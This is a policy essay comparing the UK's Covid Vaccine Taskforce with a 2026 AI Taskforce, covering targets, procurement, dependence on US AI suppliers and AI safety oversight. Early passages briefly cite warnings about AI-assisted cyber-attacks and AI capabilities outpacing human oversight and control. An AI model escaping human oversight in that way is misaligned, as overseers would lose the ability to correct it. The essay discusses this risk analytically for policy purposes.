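The government relaxed some spending rules in 2020 because people were dying every day. Burnham came close to describing a comparable danger when the Liaison Committee questioned him on 30 November. According to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. He also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) had warned him the day before that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

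On this evidence, someone could reasonably argue that AI is already an emergency. A department that takes months to approve the business case for a security tool may lose its data to attackers in the meantime. If AI development is speeding up, a government that keeps to its usual timetable will fall further behind.

There is also a good case against treating the AI Taskforce's work as an emergency. AISI called its conclusion "highly uncertain", and Burnham gave no figures for the attacks, so part of the rise could reflect better detection or reporting. He also told the MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody. Even if the danger is as serious as AISI fears, it comes from cyber-attacks and AI systems that people cannot control, whereas the Taskforce's main job is to spread AI through public services. A three-month delay to a council's planning tool would be a problem, but not an emergency.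 Hasty adoption could even increase the danger, since each badly checked system gives attackers another way in.

The case for urgency is therefore much stronger for security than for the rest of the taskforce's work. Ministers could let officials buy cyber defences under a faster process that expires after a year unless Parliament renews it, and publish the contracts soon after each purchase. Ordinary AI purchases should go through the usual checks. Even for security, the experience of 2020 supports speeding up the checks rather than dropping them.

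## The goal: vaccine doses compared with AI in public services

The Vaccine Taskforce had to obtain enough doses of a working vaccine, and by the middle of 2021 anyone could check whether it had succeeded. The AI Taskforce has to spread AI through public services and help the economy grow, but the government appears to have published no targets for either. Its work on public services is also more like giving people vaccines, which was the NHS's job, than buying them.

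### Bingham's goals

On 6 May 2020, Johnson gave Bingham her three objectives: vaccines for the UK, fair distribution abroad and readiness for future pandemics. He also wanted the UK at the forefront of vaccine research, manufacturing and supply, and hoped that the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it". Bingham told him that her task was to find a safe and effective vaccine wherever it came from, and that the chances of success were small. Settling the question of origin early was useful, because the first vaccine the UK used came from an American company and its German partner.

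In June she turned the objectives into seven goals for the end of the year, when she would leave. She discussed and agreed them with BEIS officials and her steering group, and wrote a page of measurable targets for each. Some of the goals were much easier to check than others:

| Goal | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Buy rights to a diverse range of vaccines that could protect high-priority groups by the first half of 2021 | Signed contracts, and the types of vaccine they covered |
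| Set up supply chains that could deliver enough for those groups by the same date, and plan for longer-term supply | Doses delivered by June 2021 |
| Fund clinical trials of every vaccine the taskforce prioritised, and make sure long-term safety monitoring was in place | Trials started and people enrolled |
| Draw up detailed deployment plans with the health department | Plans that were ready when the regulator approved a vaccine |
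| Work with other countries to improve access to vaccines | Doses and other help sent abroad, though the goal named no amount |
| Make long-term plans for future pandemics | A finished strategy, which could still be a poor one |
| Educate government, Parliament and commentators about vaccines | Nothing obvious |

The first two goals specify a product, a group of people and a date. The taskforce could not declare success by itself, because the medicines regulator decided whether each vaccine was good enough to use. It did well on both goals. By November 2020 it had deals for seven vaccines of four types, and the NHS in England had offered a first dose to all nine priority groups by 15 April 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022).

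The later goals are vaguer, though Bingham's pages of targets may have made them more precise. Preparing for future pandemics has been the hardest of Johnson's objectives to complete. In April 2026, Hallett was still recommending an expert panel to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs, in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*.

Bingham's six-month term pushed everyone to decide quickly. It was less useful for judging her results, because she left in December 2020 and the most important dates in her goals fell in the next six months. When she left, MPs could count her contracts and read her plans, but could not yet know how many people the vaccines would protect.

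### How the NHS gave the vaccines

Several other bodies had to act before a dose bought by the taskforce could protect anyone. A committee of independent experts advised on who should have each vaccine first. The health department planned the campaign in England, NHS England ran it, and Public Health England helped store and distribute the doses. Family doctors, pharmacies, hospitals and vaccination centres gave the injections. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran campaigns through their own health services.

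Giving people the vaccines was at least as big a job as buying them. The National Audit Office calculated that the UK was paying an average of £15.02 per dose under its contracts, while giving a dose in England cost an average of £25.70. The two averages cover different sets of doses, so the comparison is only rough. Officials expected to need 60,000 vaccinators and 65,000 other staff at the peak, and the government changed the law so that more kinds of people could give injections.

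The NHS could build on GP surgeries that already gave flu vaccines every winter. It also built a national system to record each vaccination, and dashboards that showed managers current uptake and supply. These tools helped when the original plan proved partly wrong. NHS England had expected GPs and pharmacies to give 56% of doses and vaccination centres 41%. By the end of October 2021, the shares were 71% and 21%. The change probably saved money, because a dose cost £34 to give at a vaccination centre and £24 at a GP surgery or pharmacy.

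The main results were better than planned. The NHS met its target of vaccinating two thirds of adults in England by 19 July 2021. This must mean two doses, since Hallett says almost 87% had had at least one by that month. By the end of October, 85% of adults in England had had two doses, compared with the 75% that planners had assumed. Staff wasted about 4% of the supply, while officials had allowed for 15% to 20%. Across the UK, people received about 132 million doses in 2021, in the largest vaccination programme in the country's history.

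Hallett cites a study which estimated that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023, among people aged 25 or older. The UK Health Security Agency had earlier estimated that they prevented up to 128,000 deaths by September 2021, a much shorter period. Either figure would make the programme a great success, but both depend on assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines, so they are far less certain than the number of doses.

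The NHS did less well with children. In September 2021 the government extended the programme to children aged 12 to 15 and planned to reach them mainly through schools. The aim was to vaccinate most of them by late October, but only 25% had had a dose by then. The NHS later let them use other vaccination sites, and the figure reached 58% by the end of January 2022. The country had plenty of vaccine by the autumn, so the difficulty was mostly in getting it to children.

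### Uneven uptake and trust

The national average also hid large differences between groups. The National Audit Office found that by the end of October 2021, 86% of White British adults in England had had two doses, but only 48% of adults of Chinese origin and 49% of those of Black Caribbean origin. Among women who gave birth that month, 29% had had two doses.

Age explains only some of the ethnic gap in vaccination. Younger adults were less likely to get vaccinated, and some ethnic groups are younger than others, but there was also a gap among people aged 50 and over. *Praise for Covid vaccine roll-out* (Tonkin, 2026) reports the Inquiry's finding that 96% of White British people in this age group had had a first dose by late June 2021. The figure was 20% lower for Black African people and 29% lower for Black Caribbean people.

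Many of those who did not get vaccinated worried about safety and side effects. Hallett attributes this partly to false information online, but also found that distrust of authority was a significant cause in the UK. She recommends that governments consult local networks about vaccination campaigns and measure which methods raise uptake. Measurement is especially relevant to AI, because the government could otherwise spend years on training courses and publicity without learning which of them persuade people to use a new tool.

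The AI Taskforce could face distrust from both staff and the public. Staff may refuse to use a tool they think is unreliable or likely to replace them, and the public may object to a hospital or benefits office using AI on their records. A rising national average could also hide a widening gap between hospitals if well-run ones take up AI quickly and struggling ones do not.

### The AI Taskforce's remit and targets

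The AI Taskforce's remit covers strategy, growth and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Adoption corresponds to the vaccine rollout. In 2020 there was no Covid-19 vaccine and every country wanted one, so the urgent problem was getting it. A hospital or council can already buy good AI tools, although secure access to the most advanced models is a separate question. It is harder to get thousands of people to change how they work so that the tools are useful.

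Getting staff to use AI is in some ways harder than the vaccine rollout was. Most people wanted the vaccine and an injection takes a few minutes, but staff have to keep using an AI tool. The Vaccine Taskforce's record offers little evidence on whether a central unit can get staff to do this, and the NHS rollout is a better source of lessons. Its managers set a clear national goal and collected good data, but let GPs and pharmacies do far more of the work than planned.

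By early December 2026 the government appeared not to have published any numerical target for the AI Taskforce, or a date by which it should finish. In the Cabinet Office announcement, Burnham said he wanted "good growth in every postcode". AI's contribution to this would be very hard to measure, because growth has many causes. HM Treasury says the government has set up an AI Economics Institute to study AI's effects on the economy, and its work may eventually help with this. In October HM Treasury listed "speeding up public services", a general aim rather than a target, among the benefits of its new AI spending.

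The remit could also lead to the kind of conflict that Bingham settled with Johnson at the start. The taskforce has to improve public services and help British business, but the best tool for a hospital may be foreign, and the government has not said which aim comes first.

There is a reasonable case for waiting before setting targets. AI is changing quickly, and a number chosen in July 2026 might have looked foolish by December. Ministers have also damaged their credibility before by quoting large numbers. The government has claimed that digitisation could bring productivity savings of £45 billion a year, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists this figure under "hype". The committee's MPs think such claims confuse and demoralise civil servants and teach them that the government rewards optimism more than honesty.

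The case is weaker now than it was in July. Bingham wrote her goals within about six weeks of starting, when she did not know whether any vaccine would work. She could set them because they described what the country needed and left open which products would provide it. The AI Taskforce could likewise set a goal for how long people wait for a decision on a benefit claim, for example, without naming the technology. The taskforce may not need an end date, since public bodies will be adopting AI for many years, but its goals need deadlines so that people can tell whether it is late.

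The government's wider plans for digital services have the same gap. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in June 2026 that the official roadmap had no overall measures of success. The committee listed earlier projects that had cost too much or delivered too little, including the NHS's National Programme for IT and GOV.UK Verify, an online identity service.

### What stands in the way

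The most basic obstacle is legacy systems, the officials' term for computer systems that are out of date and often insecure or expensive to maintain. An AI tool can save a lot of time if it can read a patient's record and write to it. But if the record is in a legacy system that cannot connect to other software, someone has to copy text between screens, which can use up most of the time saved.

The government does not know reliably how bad its old systems are. MPs asked for a prioritised list of old systems across government. DSIT replied in May 2026 that it could not produce one from its 2024 data, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), a summary on a website that covers parliamentary documents. The data left out some systems, nobody had updated it, and the scores for how bad each system was did not match the inefficiency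 that system caused. DSIT was probably right not to publish a misleading list, but the AI Taskforce needs a reliable one to know where AI tools will work.

Spending data is also poor. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology. Emily Middleton, a director general at DSIT, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this spending suffered from "serious fragmentation". Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State said officials had tried to map the spending, but the work took so long that they did not want to repeat it every year. Without such figures, a department will find it hard to show that an AI tool has saved money.

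DSIT had promised the Public Accounts Committee that it would deal with several of these problems early in 2026. On 18 May Emran Mian, its permanent secretary, wrote to say that most of the work would be late. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) gives the old and new dates:

| Task | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost, and what it costs to leave them in place | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
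| Track the money meant for fixing or replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Improve the ways public bodies buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Report on digital skills reforms | March 2026 | Completed in May 2026 |
| Strengthen digital leadership in departments and their reporting on AI | June 2026 | December 2026 |

Mian explained that DSIT had needed time to find enough staff and money for the first task, and that government had reorganised its digital work in the meantime. These reasons are believable, and delays of some months are common in large organisations. But the Vaccine Taskforce agreed all seven of its vaccine deals in six months, and DSIT took longer than that to postpone a way of measuring old systems. The comparison is a little unfair because the Vaccine Taskforce had to reach agreement with a few companies, while DSIT had to deal with every department, as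 the AI Taskforce does now. Burnham abolished DSIT two months after Mian's letter, so other departments inherited the new deadlines during another reorganisation.

The government is also short of people with the right skills. Mian wrote to the committee again on 14 July, and this time the government had a numerical target. It wants digital, data and cyber specialists to rise from about 5% of the civil service to 10% by 2030. He admitted that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts", so it is hard to know whether 10% would be enough. The share can also rise without new recruits if the rest of the civil service shrinks. To attract specialists, the government was planning pay reforms by the end of the 2026-27 financial year, along with apprenticeships and retraining. The 10% target belongs to the wider digital programme, and the AI Taskforce has not publicly adopted it.

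Small companies find it particularly difficult to sell AI to public bodies. In August HM Treasury wrote that smaller companies were "too often" locked out of public contracts because they lacked the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger ones. Mian reported that one purchasing system for AI now gave public bodies access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. A place on that system does not mean that a company has won any work, so the number of contracts that small companies win would be a better measure of their access to public work.

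Officials have also disagreed with MPs about when a task is finished. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee complained in June that the government had marked several of the committee's recommendations on technology suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out. DSIT reported in May that its work on skills was complete, but the committee wrote back in June to ask about progress. Clear measures of success would prevent some of these arguments.

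### How three measures would judge one hospital tool

Whether a project looks successful can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 doctors buys an AI tool that drafts the letter a doctor sends to a patient's GP after an appointment. The example is invented, but such a tool would fit the NHS productivity competition that the government launched in August.

Before the hospital buys the tool, each doctor writes 20 letters a week and spends ten minutes on each. The letters reach GPs an average of ten days after the appointment. The hospital buys a licence for every doctor at £300 a year. A year later, 600 doctors have used the tool in the past month, but only 250 use it for all their letters. These 250 still have to check and correct each draft, so a letter takes them seven minutes. Each of them saves three minutes a letter, or one hour a week.

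| Measure | Result after a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | All 1,000 doctors have one | Complete success |
| Any use in the past month | 600 doctors | Fairly good |
| Regular use | 250 doctors | Disappointing |
| Doctors' time | 250 hours saved a week, or 7.5% of all time spent on letters | Modest success |
| Time until the GP gets the letter | Ten days, as before | Failure |

Patients would notice only the last result. The letters still take ten days because the tool cannot connect to the hospital's old records system, so a secretary has to copy each one across by hand. Faster drafting only makes the secretary's backlog build up sooner. Replacing the records system first would have helped patients more, but the hospital could not have learned this by counting licences or users.

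Counting licences would also encourage waste. The hospital spends £300,000 a year and saves about 11,500 hours over 46 working weeks, which comes to £26 an hour. That may be good value if the doctors use the time to see patients. But if the hospital had bought licences only for the 250 regular users, it would have saved the same time for £75,000, or about £6.50 an hour. A manager with a target for licences would still have had a reason to buy the other 750.

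The vaccine programme had the same three kinds of measure: doses bought, doses given and lives saved. Counting doses given worked well because clinical trials had already shown that the vaccines protected people. Most AI tools have no such evidence when an organisation starts using them, so the number of users is a much weaker measure of benefit. Even a heavily used system can cause serious harm. Post Office branches across the country used the Horizon accounting system every day, and its faults led to one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history.

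Measuring results takes more work, because they can change for reasons other than the AI tool. If the hospital hired three more secretaries in the same year, letters would arrive sooner and the hospital might credit the tool. To check, it could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinics first and compare them with the rest. It would also need to check a sample of letters for errors such as wrong drug doses, which are worse than delays.

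A good target for this hospital might be to get nine out of ten letters to GPs within three days by the end of 2027, with no increase in errors. Like Bingham's first two goals, it includes a result and a date, and GPs outside the hospital could confirm whether the letters had arrived. The AI Taskforce could agree a few targets like this with the departments that run each service, and publish the starting figures before anyone buys a tool.

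## Buying from powerful foreign suppliers

The Vaccine Taskforce bought from companies that had much bigger customers. It got doses early by making itself useful to those companies, but in 2021 it still needed foreign governments to let some of the doses be exported. The AI Taskforce will depend mostly on American suppliers, and in June 2026 an order from the US government took away two of the best AI models overnight.

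### A small customer for vaccines

The health department planned for 30 million people, who would need 60 million doses of a two-dose vaccine. This is probably why three of the taskforce's orders were for exactly that number, while its order for Janssen's single-dose vaccine was half as large. These orders were modest by world standards. In 2020 the US had about 330 million people, the EU about 450 million and Japan about 126 million, so a company short of doses had good reason to supply them first.

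Bingham told the Covid Inquiry that successive governments had failed to build or keep up relationships with vaccine companies, and that civil servants were generally suspicious of these companies.

The taskforce tried to make up for this by being an unusually helpful customer. It paid early and offered to fund clinical trials in Britain through the National Institute for Health Research, with large-scale laboratory testing and support from the medicines regulator. Divya Chadha Manek, who led this work, already knew the companies that ran vaccine trials in the UK. Novavax began a trial of about 15,000 people there in September 2020, and could recruit quickly because volunteers had already signed up on an NHS register.

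Ian McCubbin's team helped with manufacturing. It could draw on a group of British companies and universities that had started working together on vaccine production in February 2020, before the taskforce existed. Ruth Todd worked with the security services to spot threats to the vaccine supply.

This help mattered most to small companies. Pfizer could pay for its own trials and factories, and it cared more about quick decisions and legal protection. The UK made little use of the vaccines from Novavax and Valneva, so being a good customer probably contributed less to the early campaign than its reputation suggests. The approach was still sensible, because in summer 2020 nobody knew which company would finish first.

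### The EU's scheme and the Oxford vaccine

In June 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, began buying vaccines on behalf of all member states. The UK had left the EU in January but was still in a transition period, and the Commission invited it to take part. Ministers declined on 10 July. They said the UK would have no say in which companies the Commission approached, what it paid or when the doses came. The UK would also have had to stop its own talks with any company on the Commission's list.

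The UK would have lost a lot by accepting that last condition. It already had an outline deal with AstraZeneca and was ten days away from one with Pfizer and BioNTech. The Commission had more bargaining power, and it reportedly paid less per dose for the AstraZeneca vaccine. But a lower price mattered little when each month of the pandemic did so much damage, and the UK was right to put speed first. Its advantage lasted only months, and by the end of August 2021 the EU had fully vaccinated 70% of its adults.

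The UK's strongest bargaining advantage was Oxford University's vaccine. Oxford first discussed a partnership with the American company Merck, and ministers worried that the US government might keep the doses for Americans. Oxford instead chose AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company that agreed to supply the vaccine without profit during the pandemic and to serve the UK first. British plants made much of the UK's supply. Having this vaccine also put the UK under less pressure to reach deals with other suppliers.

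UK production of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine was slow to start. In May 2020 the government hoped for 30 million doses by September, but only about half a million were ready when the NHS began using the vaccine on 4 January 2021.

### The vaccine export disputes of 2021

Later that month, AstraZeneca told the Commission that it would deliver far fewer doses by the end of March than planned. The Commission demanded doses from the company's British plants, which the EU's contract listed among the possible sources. Pascal Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, told the newspaper *la Repubblica* that the UK had made its agreement three months before the EU and had secured first claim on the British plants' output.

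The EU signed its formal contract on 27 August, only a day before the UK. The work the UK had begun in the spring helped it. The outline deal in May gave the British plants more time to fix their production problems, and the terms gave the UK priority.

On 29 January the Commission began requiring permission for vaccine exports. It also planned to use an emergency clause in the Brexit agreement to control vaccines crossing the Irish border, but dropped the idea within hours. In March, Italy stopped 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from going to Australia, with the Commission's support. This was alarming for the UK because its Pfizer doses came from a plant in Belgium, and a contract with Pfizer could not force the Belgian authorities to allow their export.

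The Commission never stopped a shipment to the UK. One reason may be that Pfizer's vaccine needed fatty molecules called lipids, some of which a Yorkshire company, Croda, could supply. If each side had blocked exports, both could have lost doses. The UK did worse with India. Five million of the ten million doses it had bought there were late because the Indian government held back exports as infections rose.

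A contract could therefore put the UK ahead of other customers, but the government of the country where the factory was could still override it. The UK was safest with doses made at home, and next safest when the other side also needed something from the UK.

### How Britain lost two AI models

At 10:21 pm London time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

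The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the government had been concerned about cybersecurity safeguards, and that a group of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier under a separate approval.

British users lost the two models for about 18 days. The direct harm was probably small, because Anthropic's other models kept working. But customers who wanted the newest technology could not simply go to a competitor, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Coleman and Lawrence write that the controls also cut off AISI, although it had been one of a handful of organisations to get Mythos before release.

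Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

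The White House dropped the request in October, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) adds in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change followed private lobbying by Narayan. Britain can evidently win these arguments, but it has to argue each one separately with a government that has no contractual obligation to it.

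### Trading sites and power for access

Coleman and Lawrence think the AI Taskforce's main mission should be to secure a lasting guarantee, before this parliament ends, that Britain can use the most advanced AI models. They consider wider use of AI in Whitehall much less valuable.

The main proposal is "compute for access". American AI developers need places to build data centres, electricity to run them and local communities that will tolerate them. Britain would offer favourable terms on all of these in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If Washington restricted exports again, the companies would have reasons to lobby on Britain's behalf, because they would already have expensive buildings there and contracts to honour.

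This proposal is the nearest equivalent to what the Vaccine Taskforce did. Early payment appealed to vaccine makers that had to build factories before they had anything to sell. Leading AI companies can raise money from investors but cannot easily get grid connections, and the proposal correctly identifies this shortage.

Companies cannot guarantee access that their government can forbid. In June, Anthropic cut off its customers in Britain because it had to obey the law. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of through commercial contracts. Britain would then be dealing with the party that controls access, but the guarantees may not be much firmer. Chatham House wrote in July that the US-UK technology deal signed during President Trump's state visit was reportedly on hold. After the June controls ended, Chatham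 House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the administration's approach as volatile, and Washington has since reversed itself again over AISI.

Putting the computers in Britain does not remove American control either. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so British users could not have used even a model running in Teesside. Computer Weekly reported that a British cloud company told a House of Lords inquiry that the US Cloud Act lets American authorities request data from providers under US jurisdiction, even when the data is stored abroad.

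Britain might also pay too much. Slow grid connections already make data centres worth less in Britain than in America, so the favourable terms would have to make up that difference to attract anyone. Chatham House points out that energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular.

People already disagree about who gains from such terms. At a hearing in July, published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Liam Byrne put to Narayan Baroness Kidron's argument that American companies benefit most from AI growth zones, partly through cheap electricity. In these zones, the government speeds up planning and power for data centres. Narayan replied that they had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money. He added that 70% to 75% of a data centre's value goes to the makers of its chips,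 who are elsewhere, though this supports Kidron's argument more than it answers it.

The proposal is still worth trying in a modest form. Britain will host some data centres anyway, and it would be foolish to give developers quick planning decisions and scarce power without asking for anything in return. Ministers should treat any promise of access as one more reason for a company to argue Britain's case, and not design a benefits system that depends on it.

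Coleman and Lawrence also think Britain can bargain with its technical skill. For example, if the US and China agreed to slow AI development, each would need a way to check that the other was not secretly training new models. Coleman and Lawrence want the AI Taskforce to support British companies that make this checking technology, partly by buying their hardware. This is unlikely to work, since no such agreement exists, but it resembles Croda's position in 2021 because a country is harder to cut off if it makes something the other side needs.

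### The call for a sovereignty plan

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet, warned Narayan in a July letter that Britain could become "a high-value AI customer" with little power to shape the technology. The letter became public on 19 October. The council defines AI sovereignty as having enough influence over how people develop and use AI to meet the UK's goals, gain economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). This goal is more realistic than trying to make everything in the UK.

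The council wants ministers to decide which capabilities Britain needs, where it can safely depend on others and where it has a real chance of leading. According to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, it made four recommendations:

- map the country's AI infrastructure
- appoint one official to coordinate investment decisions
- strengthen skills, research and access to data
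- test British models in public services, including health and national security, while keeping access to the leading foreign ones

The council suggested setting aside time on national supercomputers for these tests. It also asked the government to consider an open-source British model that the Alan Turing Institute has proposed.

Some of this criticism is hard to dispute. *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that UKAI, a trade body, similarly complained in October that the government's approach was too fragmented. The AI Taskforce would be an obvious place for the coordinating official, but Vallance, Narayan and Ilott already share its leadership, so ministers would do better to give the job to one of them than to create another post.

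The British model is the weak point. If it is worse than the foreign ones, hospitals will use it only because they are told to, and patients will get worse care. The council sensibly asks for tests before wide use, which would show whether the model is good enough. But a model that was adequate at launch could be obsolete within a year unless the government kept paying for new versions.

Chatham House is wary of purely national projects and would rather the UK pooled money with other countries that have the same worry. That would spread the cost, but the partners would have to agree on what to build and who could use it in a crisis. The EU's vaccine scheme got a good price by pooling money, but it was slower.

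### Where ministers have chosen to compete

Narayan had already told Byrne's committee that the government was not going to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model, the kind behind Claude and ChatGPT. It would support other areas of AI where he thinks Britain is strong, such as computer vision and discovering drugs and materials. He also wants British companies to design chips for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training it.

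He described his approach as a ladder. Britain should first get enough of the things it cannot make, then buy them from several suppliers, and finally build its own in a few chosen areas. He said he had negotiated for 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to come to the UK. The £500 million Sovereign AI Unit supports British start-ups in sectors that Leong (2025), a government whip, called strategically important.

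The government is probably right not to compete on language models, given what the leading companies spend. But this leaves Britain dependent on foreign suppliers for the product it is most likely to use in offices, hospitals and cyber-defence. Google DeepMind, the largest AI laboratory in London, does not solve this, because it belongs to an American company. Britain has no frontier language model equivalent to the Oxford vaccine, and the government does not plan to create one.

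The second step of the ladder also has a flaw. To reduce Britain's reliance on Nvidia, Narayan encouraged British chip companies and went to see Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, which are all American. Buying from these three protects Britain if one company raises its prices or runs out of stock, but not if the US restricts exports. Designing inference chips in Britain would help more, but Narayan himself spoke of that taking three to five years, and Britain would probably still need foreign factories to make the most advanced ones.

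### Doses, models and downloadable fallbacks

Once a vaccine dose had reached a British warehouse, no foreign government could take it back. Most of the best AI models run on their makers' computers and customers use them over the internet, so access can end suddenly. Buyers cannot stockpile this kind of service as they can vaccine doses. Chips are more like vaccines in this respect. Narayan's 100,000 processors would keep working after an export ban, although they would slowly fall behind newer ones.

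The speed of change makes long contracts difficult. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the controls on Mythos 5. If the AI Taskforce had bought guaranteed access to Mythos 5 by name, the guarantee would soon have covered only an outdated model. A useful guarantee has to cover models that do not exist yet, and a company will charge a lot for that or insist on escape clauses. Public bodies that only need to summarise letters can use an older model, but those defending computer networks need the newest one because attackers may have it.

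Governments also had different motives in the two disputes. In 2021 vaccine doses were scarce, so each one sent to Britain left one fewer for Belgium or India. More factories eased the conflict. Americans lose very little when a British hospital uses the same AI model, except when computing power is short. The US government's stated worry in June was security, which Britain cannot resolve by paying more or earlier. Britain would have to persuade the Americans that British users will keep the models secure, so good cyber-defences in British government departments could improve access as much as a data centre deal.

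The best protection against being cut off is a model that Britain can download and run itself. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, so it is the closest AI equivalent to a delivered vaccine dose. Coleman and Lawrence want critical systems to have a fallback of this kind. They also want a target for inference capacity under British legal and operational control, set high enough to keep essential public, scientific and security work going if foreign access stops. Chatham House also favours having enough capacity in Britain for critical inference, and would let start-ups and universities use any spare capacity.

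Downloadable models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which raises security questions. The buyer also takes over work that the supplier used to do. A benefits office that wanted to switch within a day would need a model already installed on servers it could use and tested on its own cases, as well as staff who knew how to run and secure it.

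The AI Taskforce could test how ready departments are by having each critical service run on its fallback for one day a year. Some services would fail the first time, and it would be much better to learn that in a planned test than during an unexpected outage.

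## Who judges safety

The Vaccine Taskforce bought Covid-19 vaccines, but a regulator judged whether they were safe to use and could have rejected all of them. No UK body has the same power over advanced AI. AISI tests models for the government, but it is now part of the same office as the AI Taskforce and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

### How the vaccine decisions were divided

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) judged whether each vaccine was safe, effective and well made. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), a group of independent experts, then advised ministers on who should have it and in what order. The JCVI put care home residents and their carers first, followed by people over 80 and front-line health and care workers.

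A company could therefore sign a contract with the taskforce and still be unable to supply any doses. Bingham accepted this from the start, and told Johnson that the point of paying early was to have doses ready if the MHRA approved them.

The separation was less complete in law than in practice. The MHRA is an agency of the health department, and its temporary approvals were legally decisions by ministers. Hancock, the Health Secretary, sat on the panel that approved the purchase of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and was also formally responsible for allowing its use. He accepted the MHRA's advice and would have found it very hard to overrule. The agency had its own scientists and long-established standards, and a separate expert body, the Commission on Human Medicines, also examined the evidence.

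The MHRA saved time mainly by changing the order of its work. Normally a company finishes its trials and then sends the regulator everything at once. In 2020 the MHRA used a rolling review, examining laboratory results, early trial data and manufacturing records as they arrived. By the time Pfizer and BioNTech had the final results of a trial of about 43,000 people in November, the agency had already read much of the rest of the submission. It approved the vaccine on 2 December under an emergency rule that allows temporary supply before a full licence.

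The agency also worked closely with the people whose products it was judging. One of Bingham's goals was to run clinical trials with the MHRA's support, so that companies would collect the evidence the agency needed. This could have made the agency too friendly to them. Anthony Fauci, the leading US infectious disease official, said Britain had rushed its approval. He apologised the next day, and regulators in the US and the EU approved the same vaccine within three weeks.

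In her April 2026 report on vaccines (Module 4), Hallett found that Covid-19 vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and regulatory approval before rollout, and that officials had quickly identified and monitored safety concerns. She wants future governments to keep the faster approval process, which she thinks they can do "without compromising on public safety". She also recommended giving regulators up-to-date patient data from across the UK, so that they can spot side effects sooner. Hallett concluded that the government's payment scheme for the small minority of people harmed by a vaccine needs reform.

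### When the experts changed their advice

The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine shows why it helped to have separate bodies for separate questions. By the end of March 2021, the MHRA had received reports of 79 cases of a rare kind of blood clot after about 20 million doses, or roughly four per million. About 12,000 people had received the vaccine in the trials the MHRA reviewed before approving it, so at that rate the trials had only about a 5% chance of including even one case.

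On 7 April the MHRA said that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks for most people, and kept it in use. The same day, the JCVI advised offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine because they were in less danger from Covid-19. It later extended this advice to people under 40. The government could easily follow this advice because the Vaccine Taskforce had bought several vaccines, and nobody there had to admit that buying this one was a mistake.

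Ministers sometimes went beyond the JCVI's advice. In September 2021 the committee declined to recommend vaccinating all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it thought the health benefit to them was too small. Ministers then asked the UK's four chief medical officers, who also considered lost schooling and recommended a single dose. The public could see what the JCVI had advised and why ministers had sought a second opinion.

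### What AISI does

Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) study what advanced models can do, try to get past their safeguards and develop ways to make them safer. Before the reorganisation, AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It publishes a free testing tool, Inspect, which several other countries' institutes use.

The institute concentrates on the most serious dangers. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister wrote that he had told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He said he had also set up a team there to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. A department buying software to sort benefit claims would learn from this work whether the underlying model could help a hacker, but much less about whether the software treats disabled claimants fairly.

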